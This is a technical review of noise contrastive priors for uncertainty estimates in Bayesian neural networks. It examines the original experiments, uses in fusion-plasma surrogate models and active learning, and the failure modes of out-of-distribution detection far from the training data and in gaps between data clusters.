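The introduction to the 2018 version presents this as an improvement of 0.5 nats over the state of the art and as evidence that NCPs scale. The improvement does not come from the NCP, because BBB has the same NLPD without one. BBB also has a slightly lower RMSE, but the differences in RMSE are at most 0.12 minutes (about seven seconds) and the table gives no margins of error, so these results do not show that an NCP hurts accuracy.

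Hafner and colleagues write beside the table that uncertainty estimates are not necessary when there is a large data set similar to the test data. This explanation is sensible, because with 700,000 flights, few test flights are far from any training flight, so there is little epistemic uncertainty left to estimate. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the method is easy to scale, and it does show this.

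Most of BBB's improvement over the Mondrian forest comes from better error bars. If a normal prediction uses the same standard deviation for every flight, its NLPD is lowest when that standard deviation equals the RMSE, and is then ½ ln(2π · RMSE²) + ½. This minimum is 4.70 for the Mondrian forest's RMSE and 4.62 for BBB's, so more accurate predictions account for only about 0.08 of the 0.51-nat improvement. BBB's actual NLPD of 4.38 is 0.24 below its minimum for a constant standard deviation, so its error bars must have distinguished more predictable flights from less predictable ones. A variance output can learn to do this without an NCP and perhaps without uncertain weights, but the table doesn't include a deterministic network that could confirm this.

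The tie with BBB also shows that the NCP did no visible harm where it was not needed. In the idealised calculation of how much uncertainty remains inside the data, the printed loss kept the error bars too wide however much data there was. If noise makes up half the variance of the delays, and training inputs are 1.5 times as dense as perturbed ones, as at the centre of eight independent normal variables, then by that calculation the NCP would worsen the NLPD by about 0.24 nats. The table shows no worsening to two decimal places. The runs may have used a smaller weight on the NCP term than the printed loss implies, or the shared features of a real network may prevent the effect.

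### Missing comparisons

BBB and a deterministic network are the only methods without an NCP in the active-learning runs. Hafner and colleagues did not test deep ensembles or dropout (which switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary), although both were established ways of estimating uncertainty by 2018. The workshop version cites work that used dropout for active learning on images. The experiments therefore support the claim that an NCP improves BBB, but they do not show whether BBB+NCP is a better choice than an ensemble of five ordinary networks trained separately.

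The experiments also lack a Gaussian process, which would have been the natural reference on the toy task. Exact inference takes almost no time with one input variable and a few dozen labels. It would have shown how wide the error bars should be under a stated prior, and therefore whether BBB+NCP's error bars were about right or merely wider than BBB's. The Gaussian process scores on the full flight data can't serve this purpose, because they come from other papers and from models trained on all the flights.

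No experiment directly tests calibration on OOD inputs. One could do this on the toy task by counting how often the model's 95% intervals contain the true output for inputs outside the bands. NLPD is a poor substitute because it penalizes error bars that are too wide less than ones that are too narrow. Doubling the width of correct error bars raises NLPD by 0.32 nats on average, while halving it raises NLPD by 0.81. A method whose error bars are moderately too wide will therefore look excellent compared with a baseline whose error bars are far too narrow.

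Flight delays are also the only real data set in the later version of the paper. The workshop version lists a third active-learning problem, on choosing settings for a learning algorithm, with binary features. This problem is missing from both the later version and the code that Hafner and colleagues released. The remaining experiments use at most eight inputs, so they don't test whether random noise still produces useful OOD examples when the inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The poster concludes only that NCPs are effective for low-dimensional regression, and suggests that future work on images might replace the noise with data augmentation, such as crops or colour changes.

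## How has the method been used since?

Fusion researchers have used NCPs in surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a slow simulation. A surrogate produces results almost instantly, but an ordinary one gives no warning when an input is outside the range of the simulations it was trained on. An NCP could provide that warning and help researchers choose which simulations to run next.

### A surrogate for the edge of a fusion plasma

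A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In its usual high-performance mode, the plasma's temperature and density rise steeply across a thin edge layer called the pedestal. A higher pedestal raises the pressure in the core, where most of the fusion happens. EuroPED is a physics model that predicts the pedestal, but it is too slow for tasks that need many evaluations, such as planning an experiment.

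In *EuroPED-NN*, Panera Alvarez, Ho and colleagues (2024) trained a BNN with an NCP to reproduce three of EuroPED's outputs: the electron density and temperature near the top of the pedestal, and the pedestal's width. The network's eight inputs are the scaled plasma current, the magnetic field, three numbers for the plasma's shape, the heating power, the density at the plasma's boundary and a measure of impurities.

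The data came from JET, a European tokamak in England. Of the 1,317 entries, 257 were missing a variable, and 90% of the remaining 1,060 were used for training. The network is small, with a shared layer of 20 units that feeds a separate layer for each output. These separate layers have 8 units for density, 8 for temperature and 10 for width. Training for 2,000 epochs took ten minutes on ten processor cores.

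The loss adds up three terms for each output j:

L = Σⱼ { −aⱼ ln p(yⱼ | x) + 0.1 · KL( Normal(yⱼ, 0.001²) ‖ Normal(mⱼ(x̃), vⱼ(x̃)) ) + 0.1 · KL( Normal(0, 0.0001²) ‖ Normal(0, σⱼ²(x̃)) ) }.

The first two terms are the usual NCP loss, with the output prior centred on the label. The last term pushes the noise output σⱼ towards 0.0001 at perturbed inputs. The weight aⱼ is 7 for temperature and width, and 2 for density. Panera Alvarez and colleagues describe their search for the weights as rudimentary. They chose the prior widths by trial and judgement, and advise resetting them for each new problem.

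### A narrow output prior

The output prior here has a standard deviation of only 0.001 in rescaled units, although an NCP is supposed to use a wide one. Panera Alvarez and colleagues argue that a narrow prior still widens the error bars, because the prediction at a distant perturbed input will miss the original label and the model has to predict more uncertainty to account for the error.

This agrees with the earlier result that the best variance is σ_y² + d², where d is the distance between the predicted mean and the centre of the output prior. With σ_y at 0.001, nearly all of the variance comes from d, so the best standard deviation is about 1 when the prediction is 1 away from the label and about 0.01 when it is 0.01 away. The trained uncertainty therefore reflects how much the output changes between an input and its perturbed copies. However, the narrow prior doesn't guarantee the minimum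 width that σ_y = 1 would. If the network extrapolates a flat line from a flat stretch of data, d stays small and the loss rewards narrow error bars there, even if the true function changes direction.

The input noise has twice the standard deviation of each input. For eight independent normal inputs, a typical training point would lie about 2.8 standard deviations from the centre of the data and a typical perturbed copy about 6.3, so few copies would land among the training inputs. In the idealised calculation of how much uncertainty remains inside the data, the ratio ρ at the centre would be about 44,000 for temperature and width, so the NCP term would hardly affect the fit. Correlations between the real inputs would make the ratio larger. This agrees with the paper's finding that epistemic uncertainty at the data points was consistently smaller than the noise output.

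### How accurate is it?

On the held-out JET cases, R² was 0.970 for density, 0.874 for temperature and 0.846 for width. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) Panera Alvarez and colleagues report errors below 7% for density and temperature and below 3% for width. Width has the smallest percentage error but the lowest R², presumably because it varies little across the data.

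They conclude that the mean prediction performs about as well as an ordinary network, but the scores they quote for ordinary networks come from other projects. The closest comparisons use two other NCP networks. One imitates EPED, the model EuroPED builds on, and the other was trained on JET measurements instead of simulations.

| Target | R² with an NCP | R² of another project's ordinary network |
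|---|---|---|
| Pedestal width according to EPED | 0.916 | 0.964 |
| Measured density at JET | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Measured temperature at JET | 0.70 | 0.93 |

The ordinary EPED network was trained on a different machine's range of conditions. The ordinary network for JET measurements had more inputs but lacked the boundary density, which is closely related to the pedestal density. These differences could explain every gap in the table, so the table doesn't show whether the NCP reduces accuracy. Training the same small network on the same 954 cases without the NCP term would have tested this with little computation.

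### Uncertainty away from the JET data

Panera Alvarez and colleagues drew 4,000 random inputs from within the range of the JET data and plotted the epistemic uncertainty and the noise output against distance from the data's centre. Epistemic uncertainty rose with distance, and the noise output fell. Epistemic uncertainty was lower inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. When they varied only the plasma current, the predicted density rose with it, as physicists expect, and the epistemic error bars were narrower where there were training data.

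All of this is judged from plots, which match the expected pattern only roughly, according to the paper. The random inputs are also an easy test. If the inputs were independent and normal, even the wider of the two sampling ranges would give points about 3.8 standard deviations from the centre, much closer than the typical perturbed copy at 6.3. The plots therefore mostly show uncertainty where the loss trained it directly, and give little evidence about whether it spreads further. They also don't test gaps between clusters, because a convex hull counts such a gap as inside the data.

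A more demanding test used about 50 discharges (single runs of the machine) from ASDEX Upgrade, a smaller tokamak in Germany. Most of their inputs fell outside the central 99% of the JET range. R² against EuroPED's predictions for these discharges dropped to 0.641 for density and 0.645 for temperature, so the typical error was about 60% of the spread in those predictions.

The width predictions failed because the simulations for ASDEX Upgrade used a different constant. EuroPED assumes that the pedestal's width is a constant times the square root of a pressure measure. The standard constant is 0.076, but these simulations used 0.09, which makes the pedestal 18% wider at the same pressure. No NCP could detect this change, because the constant is not among the network's inputs.

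The network trained on measurements did worse on the second machine, even for discharges whose inputs lay within the JET range. Panera Alvarez and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 entries may be too few, or that the eight inputs leave out something important. In the second case, the relation between inputs and outputs would have changed while the inputs still looked familiar, and an NCP raises uncertainty only for unfamiliar inputs.

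The reported scores for these discharges cover only the mean predictions. The true values were known, so counting how often they fell within one or two predicted standard deviations could have shown directly whether the error bars were wide enough.

### Setting the noise level where there are no data

Martin Krasser's tutorial *Reliable uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions* had already used the extra term for the noise output in 2020. Its code presets the noise level to 0.1.

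Without this term, the noise output stays untrained away from the data. Krasser's ordinary network, trained without an NCP, captured the rise in noise with x inside the bands, but its noise estimates elsewhere were unreliable. If the noise output rose from 0.1 to 1 at an input with an epistemic variance of 1, the expected information gain would fall from 2.3 to 0.35.

Panera Alvarez and colleagues say instead that the term stops the noise output from growing until a flat prediction with infinite noise becomes the most likely solution. At the training inputs, the data-fit term already prevents this, because NLPD rises without limit as σ grows. The extra term is needed only where there are no labels. Because it puts the preset first in the KL divergence, it also penalises noise that is too large much less than noise that is too small.

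Some perturbed inputs land inside the data, where the preset competes with the labels. If we leave epistemic uncertainty aside, the best noise variance is a weighted average,

σ² = (ρτ² + s₀²) / (ρ + 1),

where τ² is the true noise variance, s₀ is the preset and ρ is again the weighted ratio of training inputs to perturbed ones. In the middle of Krasser's right-hand band, ρ is about 25 and the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.28, so the estimate would be 0.275. The term does little harm there.

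Outside the bands, the true noise in Krasser's data is larger than the preset, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the centre of the gap and 0.4 at x = 1. The error is small as long as the epistemic standard deviation is about 1, because the total at x = 1 is then 1.005 instead of 1.08. Assuming almost no noise is justified for EuroPED, because the simulation always gives the same output for the same input, but it would be wrong for measurements.

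A deterministic simulation has no randomness to estimate, so within the range of the training data the noise output measures the small network's typical error. A larger network might reduce that error, so it is misleading to call it aleatoric, which implies that nothing could remove it.

### Krasser's reimplementation

All three of Krasser's networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on the same 40 points. The ordinary network reached a mean squared error of 0.039 in 4,000 epochs, close to the 0.043 of both BNNs. The BNN with NCP trained for 15,000 epochs and the plain BNN for 8,000. The NCP network's error fell slowly at first, from 0.155 to 0.146 between epochs 1,000 and 4,000. The output prior had a standard deviation of 1. Krasser included no NCP run without the extra noise term, so the plots show the effect of the two terms together.

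Krasser illustrates the input prior with σ_x = 0.2, but his training function uses 0.5. The earlier figure of 4.5 noise standard deviations between the bands and the ends of his plot therefore applies only to the illustration. With 0.5, the ends of the plot at x = ±1.5 are only 1.8 standard deviations from the nearest band, and perturbed inputs are about 7% as dense there as in the middle of the gap. The network was trained on perturbed inputs in those regions, so its high uncertainty there is weak evidence for the boundary hypothesis. The run succeeded with a noise variance of 0.25, close to the minimum of 0.3 that Hafner and colleagues needed for BBB+NCP on their version of the task.

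### Choosing which simulations to run

Aaron Ho, a co-author of *EuroPED-NN*, later led an active-learning project that used NCPs. In *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2025), Ho, Zanisi and colleagues built 16-input surrogates for QuaLiKiz, a code that calculates the amount of heat, momentum and matter that turbulence carries through a tokamak plasma. One set of networks predicted whether a type of turbulence was present, and 11 networks with NCPs predicted how much it carried.

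The learner started with about 100 labelled points. In each of 45 rounds it scored candidates from a pool of 500 million, ran QuaLiKiz on the best ones and retrained, until it had about 10,000 points. To score a candidate, it took the epistemic standard deviation minus half the noise output for each output, and added that difference divided by the predicted value so that small flows would also count. It used this score instead of expected information gain.

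On 1,000 separate test points, R² reached about 0.75 overall, and most of the NCP networks did better than networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen points. This supports the procedure as a whole more than the NCP in particular, because the learner also kept a balance between points with and without turbulence, and the NCP networks trained only on points with turbulence. Random choice may have given the comparison networks fewer useful examples.

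Ho and colleagues report that heat carried by one type of electron turbulence remained hard to predict, that later rounds neglected momentum, and that the surrogates were not yet accurate enough for use. The networks also predicted values that were too small when the true output was large. They don't know whether the architecture or the scarcity of such points caused this. An NCP centred on the labels could contribute, because it pulls each prediction towards an average of the neighbouring labels and so flattens peaks.

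### Unstable training

The same project ran into a problem that the original experiments had not reported. In early trials, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and the network usually settled afterwards on a poor solution with extremely wide error bars. Ho and colleagues traced this to the KL divergence and replaced it with the Fisher–Rao distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions they use

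D = 2√2 · artanh √( [ (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² ] / [ (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ + σ₂)² ] ).

Suppose the model and the output prior both have a standard deviation of 0.001, the prior width in this project, and their means differ by 1. The KL divergence is 500,000, and its gradient with respect to the predicted mean is 1,000,000. The Fisher–Rao distance is 19.5, with a gradient of 2.8. A narrow prior makes such cases more likely because it lets the error bars shrink wherever neighbouring labels agree. A single perturbed input with a different label then produces a very large penalty.

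The new Fisher–Rao distance also removes any doubt about the order of the two distributions, because it is the same in both orders. The KL loss that Ho and colleagues print puts the model first, and in that order the best standard deviation at a perturbed input would be 0.001 however wrong the mean was. For a fixed gap d between the means, the printed Fisher–Rao formula is smallest when the model's variance is σ_y² + d². The same variance minimizes the KL divergence in the order that Hafner and colleagues use.

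Two other changes helped. One replaced the leaky ReLU units with smoother ones. The other added a tenth of the epistemic variance to the noise variance in the data-fit term, which limits the penalty for a single miss when the noise output is tiny. With a miss of 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.001 and an epistemic standard deviation of 0.1, this cuts the NLPD from 500,000 to about 500. Ho and colleagues say its effect on the final epistemic estimate is unclear, but it lets epistemic uncertainty account for some of the misses on the training data, which makes epistemic uncertainty harder to separate from noise.

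Jumps became much rarer but did not disappear. Limiting the size of the gradients gave a worse fit, although Ho and colleagues tried only a few limits. They also tried using a single network to predict all the flows from one type of turbulence, and it did well on some outputs but failed badly on others.

### Software

Besides the original code, the method is available in Aboleth and in Bayesian Layers, a TensorFlow module that Dustin Tran and Danijar Hafner helped to write. It is also in low-cost-bnn, a TensorFlow package in which Ho and colleagues released their networks, loss functions and training routines. Panera Alvarez and colleagues published the EuroPED-NN architecture with its trained weights, so anyone with suitable pedestal data could do the missing check on its error bars without training a new network.

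## Where does the trained uncertainty fail to appear?

An NCP trains for high uncertainty only at inputs made by adding random noise to the training inputs. For all other OOD inputs, Hafner and colleagues rely on the boundary hypothesis, that high uncertainty near the edge of the data will spread outwards without further training. As support, they cite their own plots of the two-band task and an earlier paper on classifiers that reported a similar effect.

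### The experiment behind the boundary hypothesis

In that earlier paper, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term to the usual classification loss:

β · E[ KL( uniform ‖ p(y | x̃, θ) ) ].

This term pushes the predicted class probabilities at an OOD input x̃ to be more equal. It has the same form as the NCP term, with a uniform distribution as the output prior.

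Lee and colleagues' main illustration has two input variables and two classes, inside a square that runs from −50 to 50 on both axes. When they scattered 100 OOD training points over the whole square, the network was still overconfident near the data. When they took the 100 points from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the data. The smaller square covers 16% of the area, so the uncertainty spread to places without any training points. They offer their conclusion only as an intuition that the effect "might propagate" to the entire OOD space.

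Their tests on images gave mixed results. The table shows the share of OOD images that each network detected, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, LSUN scenes, and TinyImageNet small photographs of many kinds of object.

| Familiar images | OOD images in training | OOD images in the test | Detected, ordinary loss | Detected, added term |
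|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |

After training on house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network learned to detect only house numbers. Lee and colleagues then trained a generator to produce images near the boundary of the familiar data. With these images, the network detected 39.1% of the LSUN scenes, which is better than 14.0% but still misses most of them. They also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each OOD collection, so the figures may be optimistic for unanticipated kinds of image.

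A later test contradicts Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional result. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, placed OOD training points close around two clusters and tested the network across the square from −50 to 50. The network was highly confident at many points far from the data. Changing the number of hidden units or input variables did not help, and sigmoid units only made the failure less extreme. The same loss worked when the OOD training points covered the whole square. Lee and colleagues' points extended up to 20 units from the centre on each axis, which may explain why their network did better.

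Vernekar and colleagues also tried an extra "reject" class for OOD inputs. With the same training points close to the clusters, this network correctly rejected OOD inputs throughout the square. Whether uncertainty spreads therefore depends on the form of the output as well as on the training points. A plot of uncertainty for one kind of model is thus weak evidence about another kind.

### Far from the data

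For a BNN with leaky ReLU units and an uncertain last layer, one can work out what happens far away. Each unit is linear on either side of its bend. Consider a ray x = tu, which leaves the origin in a direction u as t grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a ray crosses only finitely many bends. Beyond the last one, every feature is a straight line in t, so

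hₖ(tu) = aₖt + bₖ,

v(tu) = Σₖ sₖ²(aₖt + bₖ)² ≈ t² Σₖ sₖ²aₖ² for large t.

The epistemic variance grows with the square of the distance, with or without an NCP. An NCP can change how fast it grows by changing the slopes aₖ and the weight standard deviations sₖ. The growth can be slow, as it evidently was for BBB, which used the same units but had narrow error bars just outside the bands.

The same growth eventually raises the variance above that of the output prior. The NCP term trains the standard deviation toward about 1 at perturbed inputs, but it has no effect where there are none. If the standard deviation is 1 at some distance and grows in proportion to distance, it is 10 at ten times that distance.

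Error bars that are too wide distort active learning. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the expected information gain rises from 2.3 at the nearer of those two inputs to 4.6 at the farther. A learner that samples in proportion to 1 + v/σ² would pick the farther input about 99 times as often, though both are equally unfamiliar under the output prior. If the pool contains a few extreme or faulty records, the learner could use many of its labels on them.

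The growth in epistemic standard deviation does not guarantee that the error bars are wide enough either, because the predicted mean also follows a straight line far from the data. Suppose the mean rises by 2 per unit of distance and the epistemic standard deviation by 0.5, while the true output stays near 0. The true output then stays about four standard deviations from the prediction, however far out the input is. The NCP term discourages this pattern only within the range of the perturbed inputs.

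Classifiers have a more serious problem, because their output is a probability rather than an error bar. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each class and converts these to probabilities with the softmax function. Far enough along a ray, the scores of a ReLU network change linearly with distance, so the gap between the highest and the second highest keeps growing. A two-class network is 99.3% confident when the gap is 5 and 99.995% confident when it is 10. Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, except in a network where two classes have identical slopes, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The theorem also covers leaky ReLU units.

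Training on noise can push the overconfident region outwards without removing it. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal class probabilities on noise images. Their stronger version searches around each noise image for the change that raises confidence most, and trains on the result. They tested distant inputs by multiplying noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. With this training, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

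Multiplied images are no longer valid because pixel values have fixed limits. When Hein and colleagues clipped them back to the valid range, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still gave over 95% confidence on 99.9% of them, while the noise-trained network did so on 3.4%. Noise training can therefore be a practical fix for tasks with bounded inputs, even though the theorem still holds.

### What the theorem means for the OOD classifier model

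The OOD classifier model applies a sigmoid to a single output g(x) to get its OOD probability, so it is a two-class case of the theorem. Far along a ray, g is a straight line. If it slopes upwards, the OOD probability correctly approaches 1, but if it slopes downwards, the probability approaches 0 and the model classifies the input as in-distribution.

Suppose g is 3 at a distance of 2, where perturbed inputs are common, and then falls by 0.5 per unit of distance. The OOD probability is 0.95 at a distance of 2, 0.5 at 8 and only 0.002 at 20, where the mixture uses the network's ordinary prediction with its narrow error bars. This failure is specific to the classifier, because a BNN's variance would usually grow over the same stretch.

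Minimising the loss tends to make the OOD probability slope upward at the edge of the data, because it has to rise between training inputs and the perturbed inputs beyond them. In one or two dimensions, perturbed inputs cover most directions and the slope may well stay positive, as it apparently did for Vernekar and colleagues' reject class, although they say they cannot guarantee this. With many input variables, there are far more directions than perturbed inputs, and the slope can reverse beyond the perturbed inputs without increasing the loss.

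Uncertain weights in the last layer offer a partial remedy. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse a two-class network whose score has mean m and variance v. Averaging over the weights gives approximately

confidence = sigmoid( |m| / √(1 + 0.39v) ).

Far from the data, m and √v both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio settles at a constant and the confidence stops short of 100%. For independent weights, the limit is at most

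sigmoid( ‖c‖ / (0.63 · s_min) ),

where ‖c‖ is the length of the vector of mean weights and s_min is the smallest weight standard deviation. With ‖c‖ = 1 and s_min = 1 the bound is 0.83. With s_min = 0.1 it is 0.9999999, which offers no useful protection.

In an experiment with two CIFAR-10 classes, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the last-layer weights after training. On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100, average confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. The theorem covers only two classes, and the same method failed on ten classes of handwritten digits, still giving distant noise 99.9% confidence. Using a distribution over the weights of all layers reduced that to 55.6%.

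The OOD output has two classes, so one could apply the remedy there. It would keep the OOD probability from approaching 0, but it would not correct a wrong answer, because under the same approximation, averaging over the weights never moves a probability across 0.5. An input that the classifier wrongly labels as familiar would still have an OOD probability below 0.5.

Class probabilities approach equality far from the data only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process that behaves like an infinite set of extra ReLU features. Its variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. It can be added to a trained network without changing the mean prediction. In regression, it would make the error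 bars grow faster than the mean, but they would exceed the width of a fixed output prior by even more. At ten times the distance, the added standard deviation would be about 32 times as large.

Replacing a network's units with radial basis functions, which respond only near fixed centres, can remove its uncertainty far from the data. If a BNN for regression used these functions as its last-layer features, every hₖ would approach zero there, and so would v = Σₖ hₖ²sₖ². The network would then be certain unless it had another source of variance, such as an uncertain bias. The same functions make a classifier uncertain far away, where Hein and colleagues show that its class probabilities become nearly equal.

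### Gaps between clusters

Uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data doesn't help in a gap between training points, because a path across the gap soon reaches data again. Plain Bayesian neural networks are often overconfident in such gaps, and a noise contrastive prior can reliably correct this only if its noise reaches into the gap.

If the training inputs lie in two bands, each 1 wide, with a gap of the same width between them, and σ_x is 0.1, then the gap is ten noise standard deviations wide. Training on 1,000 inputs for 1,000 passes would produce one million perturbed inputs. About 40,000 of them would land in the gap, but only about 200 in its middle half and perhaps one in its middle fifth.

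The network's behavior in the middle then depends on how its features connect the two edges. Suppose one feature is 0 on both bands and reaches 1 at 0.2 past the left edge, and its last-layer weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the feature stays at 1 until it nears the right edge, the epistemic variance is 1 across the middle, as intended.

But the variance depends on the square of the feature, so a value of −1 near the right edge satisfies the NCP term just as well. A feature that goes in a straight line from 1 to −1 passes through zero in the middle of the gap and contributes no variance there. If other features keep the standard deviation at 0.01 at that point, and the predicted mean matches the centre of the output prior, the dip adds less than 0.0001 to the average NCP loss. The two solutions then have nearly the same loss, so the starting weights and the optimiser would largely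 determine which one training reaches.

Raising σ_x to 0.25 puts about 2% of perturbed inputs in the middle half of the gap, a hundred times as many as before. The dip would then add substantially to the training loss. This might partly explain why BBB+NCP needed fairly wide noise on the original two-band task.

Choosing σ_x to match the widest gap requires knowing where the gaps are. They are easy to see on a plot with one input variable but hard to find with eight, because a gap may exist only for certain combinations of values. Noise wide enough for the widest gap may also be too wide for narrow clusters elsewhere in the data.

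### Noise in many dimensions

Adding independent noise to d input variables moves the input a distance of about σ_x√d. This distance varies between perturbed copies by only about 0.7σ_x for any d, so the variation becomes small relative to the distance as d grows.

| Input variables | Typical distance moved, σ_x = 0.1 | Variation relative to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7% |
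| 3,072 | 5.5 | 1.3% |

(A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, as in CIFAR-10, has 3,072 input values.)

The perturbed copies of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it, and almost none lie at half or twice the shell's radius. Changing σ_x changes the shell's radius but leaves its interior almost empty.

Even with only eight variables, large noise places few perturbed copies near the training inputs they came from. The fusion surrogate EuroPED-NN used noise with twice the standard deviation of each input, so only about one copy in 570 would lie within two standard deviations of its training input. The region just outside the data therefore receives few copies, except where copies of other training inputs happen to land there.

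The direction of the noise is a bigger problem. The noise moves an input by only about σ_x along any fixed direction, however many variables there are. For example, a copy of a cat photograph perturbed with σ_x = 0.1 lies 5.5 away from the original, but it has typically moved only 0.1 towards or away from a given dog photograph. The rest of the movement just makes the image grainy.

Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. If small changes in only 50 of the 3,072 directions kept an image realistic, those directions would account for about 1.6% of the squared length of random noise. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) therefore creates two kinds of samples. It perturbs training inputs along directions in which the data do not vary, and it generates samples that surround the data along the directions in which they do.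 An NCP with independent noise on each pixel produces almost no samples of the second kind.

A Bayesian neural network with a noise contrastive prior can take the same shortcut as an out-of-distribution classifier that learns to detect graininess. If the network has an uncertain weight on a graininess feature, its error bars widen only for grainy images and stay narrow for a clean photograph of an unfamiliar object.

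### Noise compared with real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, report the closest thing to a test of an NCP on images. Citing Hafner and colleagues, they distorted images with noise and trained a classifier to be uncertain about them. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and detected new OOD images no better than before. They describe this in one sentence without figures, and their classifier was not a BNN, but the geometry would lead one to expect this result.

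For their noise training, Hein and colleagues shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result to make it less obviously grainy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images by their low confidence, using networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of the same kind | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
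| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |

The benefits of training on noise do not reliably extend to unfamiliar images that resemble the training set. When the training set was CIFAR-10, training on noise made noise perfectly detectable and helped with house numbers, but did nothing for the three collections of photographs that look more like CIFAR-10. Noise helped more when the training set was house numbers, raising AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs from 0.938 to 0.960, and to 0.973 with the worst-case version.

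Outlier exposure replaces the noise with real data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to give nearly equal class probabilities on a large collection of unrelated images or text, and tested them on other out-of-distribution collections. For the CIFAR networks, they used unrelated photographs from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR.

| Familiar data | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
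|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.827 | 0.977 |

These gains are much larger and more consistent than those from noise, although the networks and test collections differ from Hein and colleagues'. Some of the advantage may come from the breadth of the web collection, which probably contains objects and scenes similar to those in the tests. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows how much breadth matters. Its training outliers were also real photographs, but only of house numbers, and it did worse than an ordinary network on other images.

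Training does not need many outliers. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, trained networks to separate one class of images from random photographs and tested whether the networks could detect images from the remaining classes. With ImageNet classes, 256 random photographs were enough for an ordinary classifier to beat the best earlier methods. Training with a single well-chosen photograph gave an AUROC of 0.793.

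Training on real outliers also has limits. Liznerski and colleagues found that random photographs were uninformative outliers for detecting manufacturing defects, such as a small flaw in an otherwise normal screw. The networks needed more outliers when the familiar data contained many classes. With fewer than 32 outliers, or with poorly matched ones, ordinary classifiers did worse than methods that also pull familiar images together around a fixed point in feature space.

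The NCP loss does not require the OOD inputs to be noise. For a fusion surrogate trained on one machine, x̃ could be the recorded settings of another machine, if the surrogate should be uncertain there. These inputs need no labels if μ_y = 0, but they do if μ_y = y, because they are not derived from training inputs whose labels they could reuse. Most regression problems have no equivalent of a web photograph collection, though, which is a good reason to use noise when there are few inputs.

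### Inputs that share features with the data

The last layer of a BNN sees only the features hₖ(x). If an unfamiliar input x′ has the same features as a training input x, then

m(x′) = m(x) and v(x′) = v(x),

whatever the distribution over the last-layer weights. The network gives both inputs the same prediction with the same error bars. This is feature collapse: the hidden layers map inputs that differ in important ways to the same place.

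Some collapse is unavoidable when the first hidden layer has fewer units than the network has inputs. With 3,072 pixel values and 50 fully connected units, an image can change in at least 3,022 independent directions without affecting any unit. The variance doesn't even grow with distance in these directions, because all the slopes aₖ are zero. Random noise always has some component in the directions that do affect the units, so the network can still lower its NCP loss without learning anything about the rest.

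Training for accuracy encourages collapse too, since a network benefits from ignoring whatever does not affect its output. The extreme case occurs in one-class methods, which train on familiar data alone and minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²,

the average squared distance between each input's features φ(x) and a fixed point c. A network that maps every possible input to c makes this loss zero and can no longer detect anything. Liznerski and colleagues mention a method that restrains the training of an existing network specifically to avoid this.

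Partial collapse probably occurs for photographs with related meanings. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, and CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks. A network that learns to tell trucks from cars and animals will probably compute similar features for both kinds of truck. Training on noise around the CIFAR-10 images doesn't teach it to separate them, which is consistent with the AUROC on CIFAR-100 staying at about 0.85 after noise training.

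Hein and colleagues also found that their noise-trained CIFAR-10 network could be made confident on noise images. Its average confidence on unaltered noise was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. When they altered each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the confidence as much as possible, the average rose to 0.985, although the altered images still looked nothing like photographs. They did not compare the hidden features directly, but a linear last layer can be this confident only if the earlier layers map the image to features that the last layer associates with a class. Training on the worst-case changes reduced the average to 0.112 and left detection of CIFAR-100 images unchanged.

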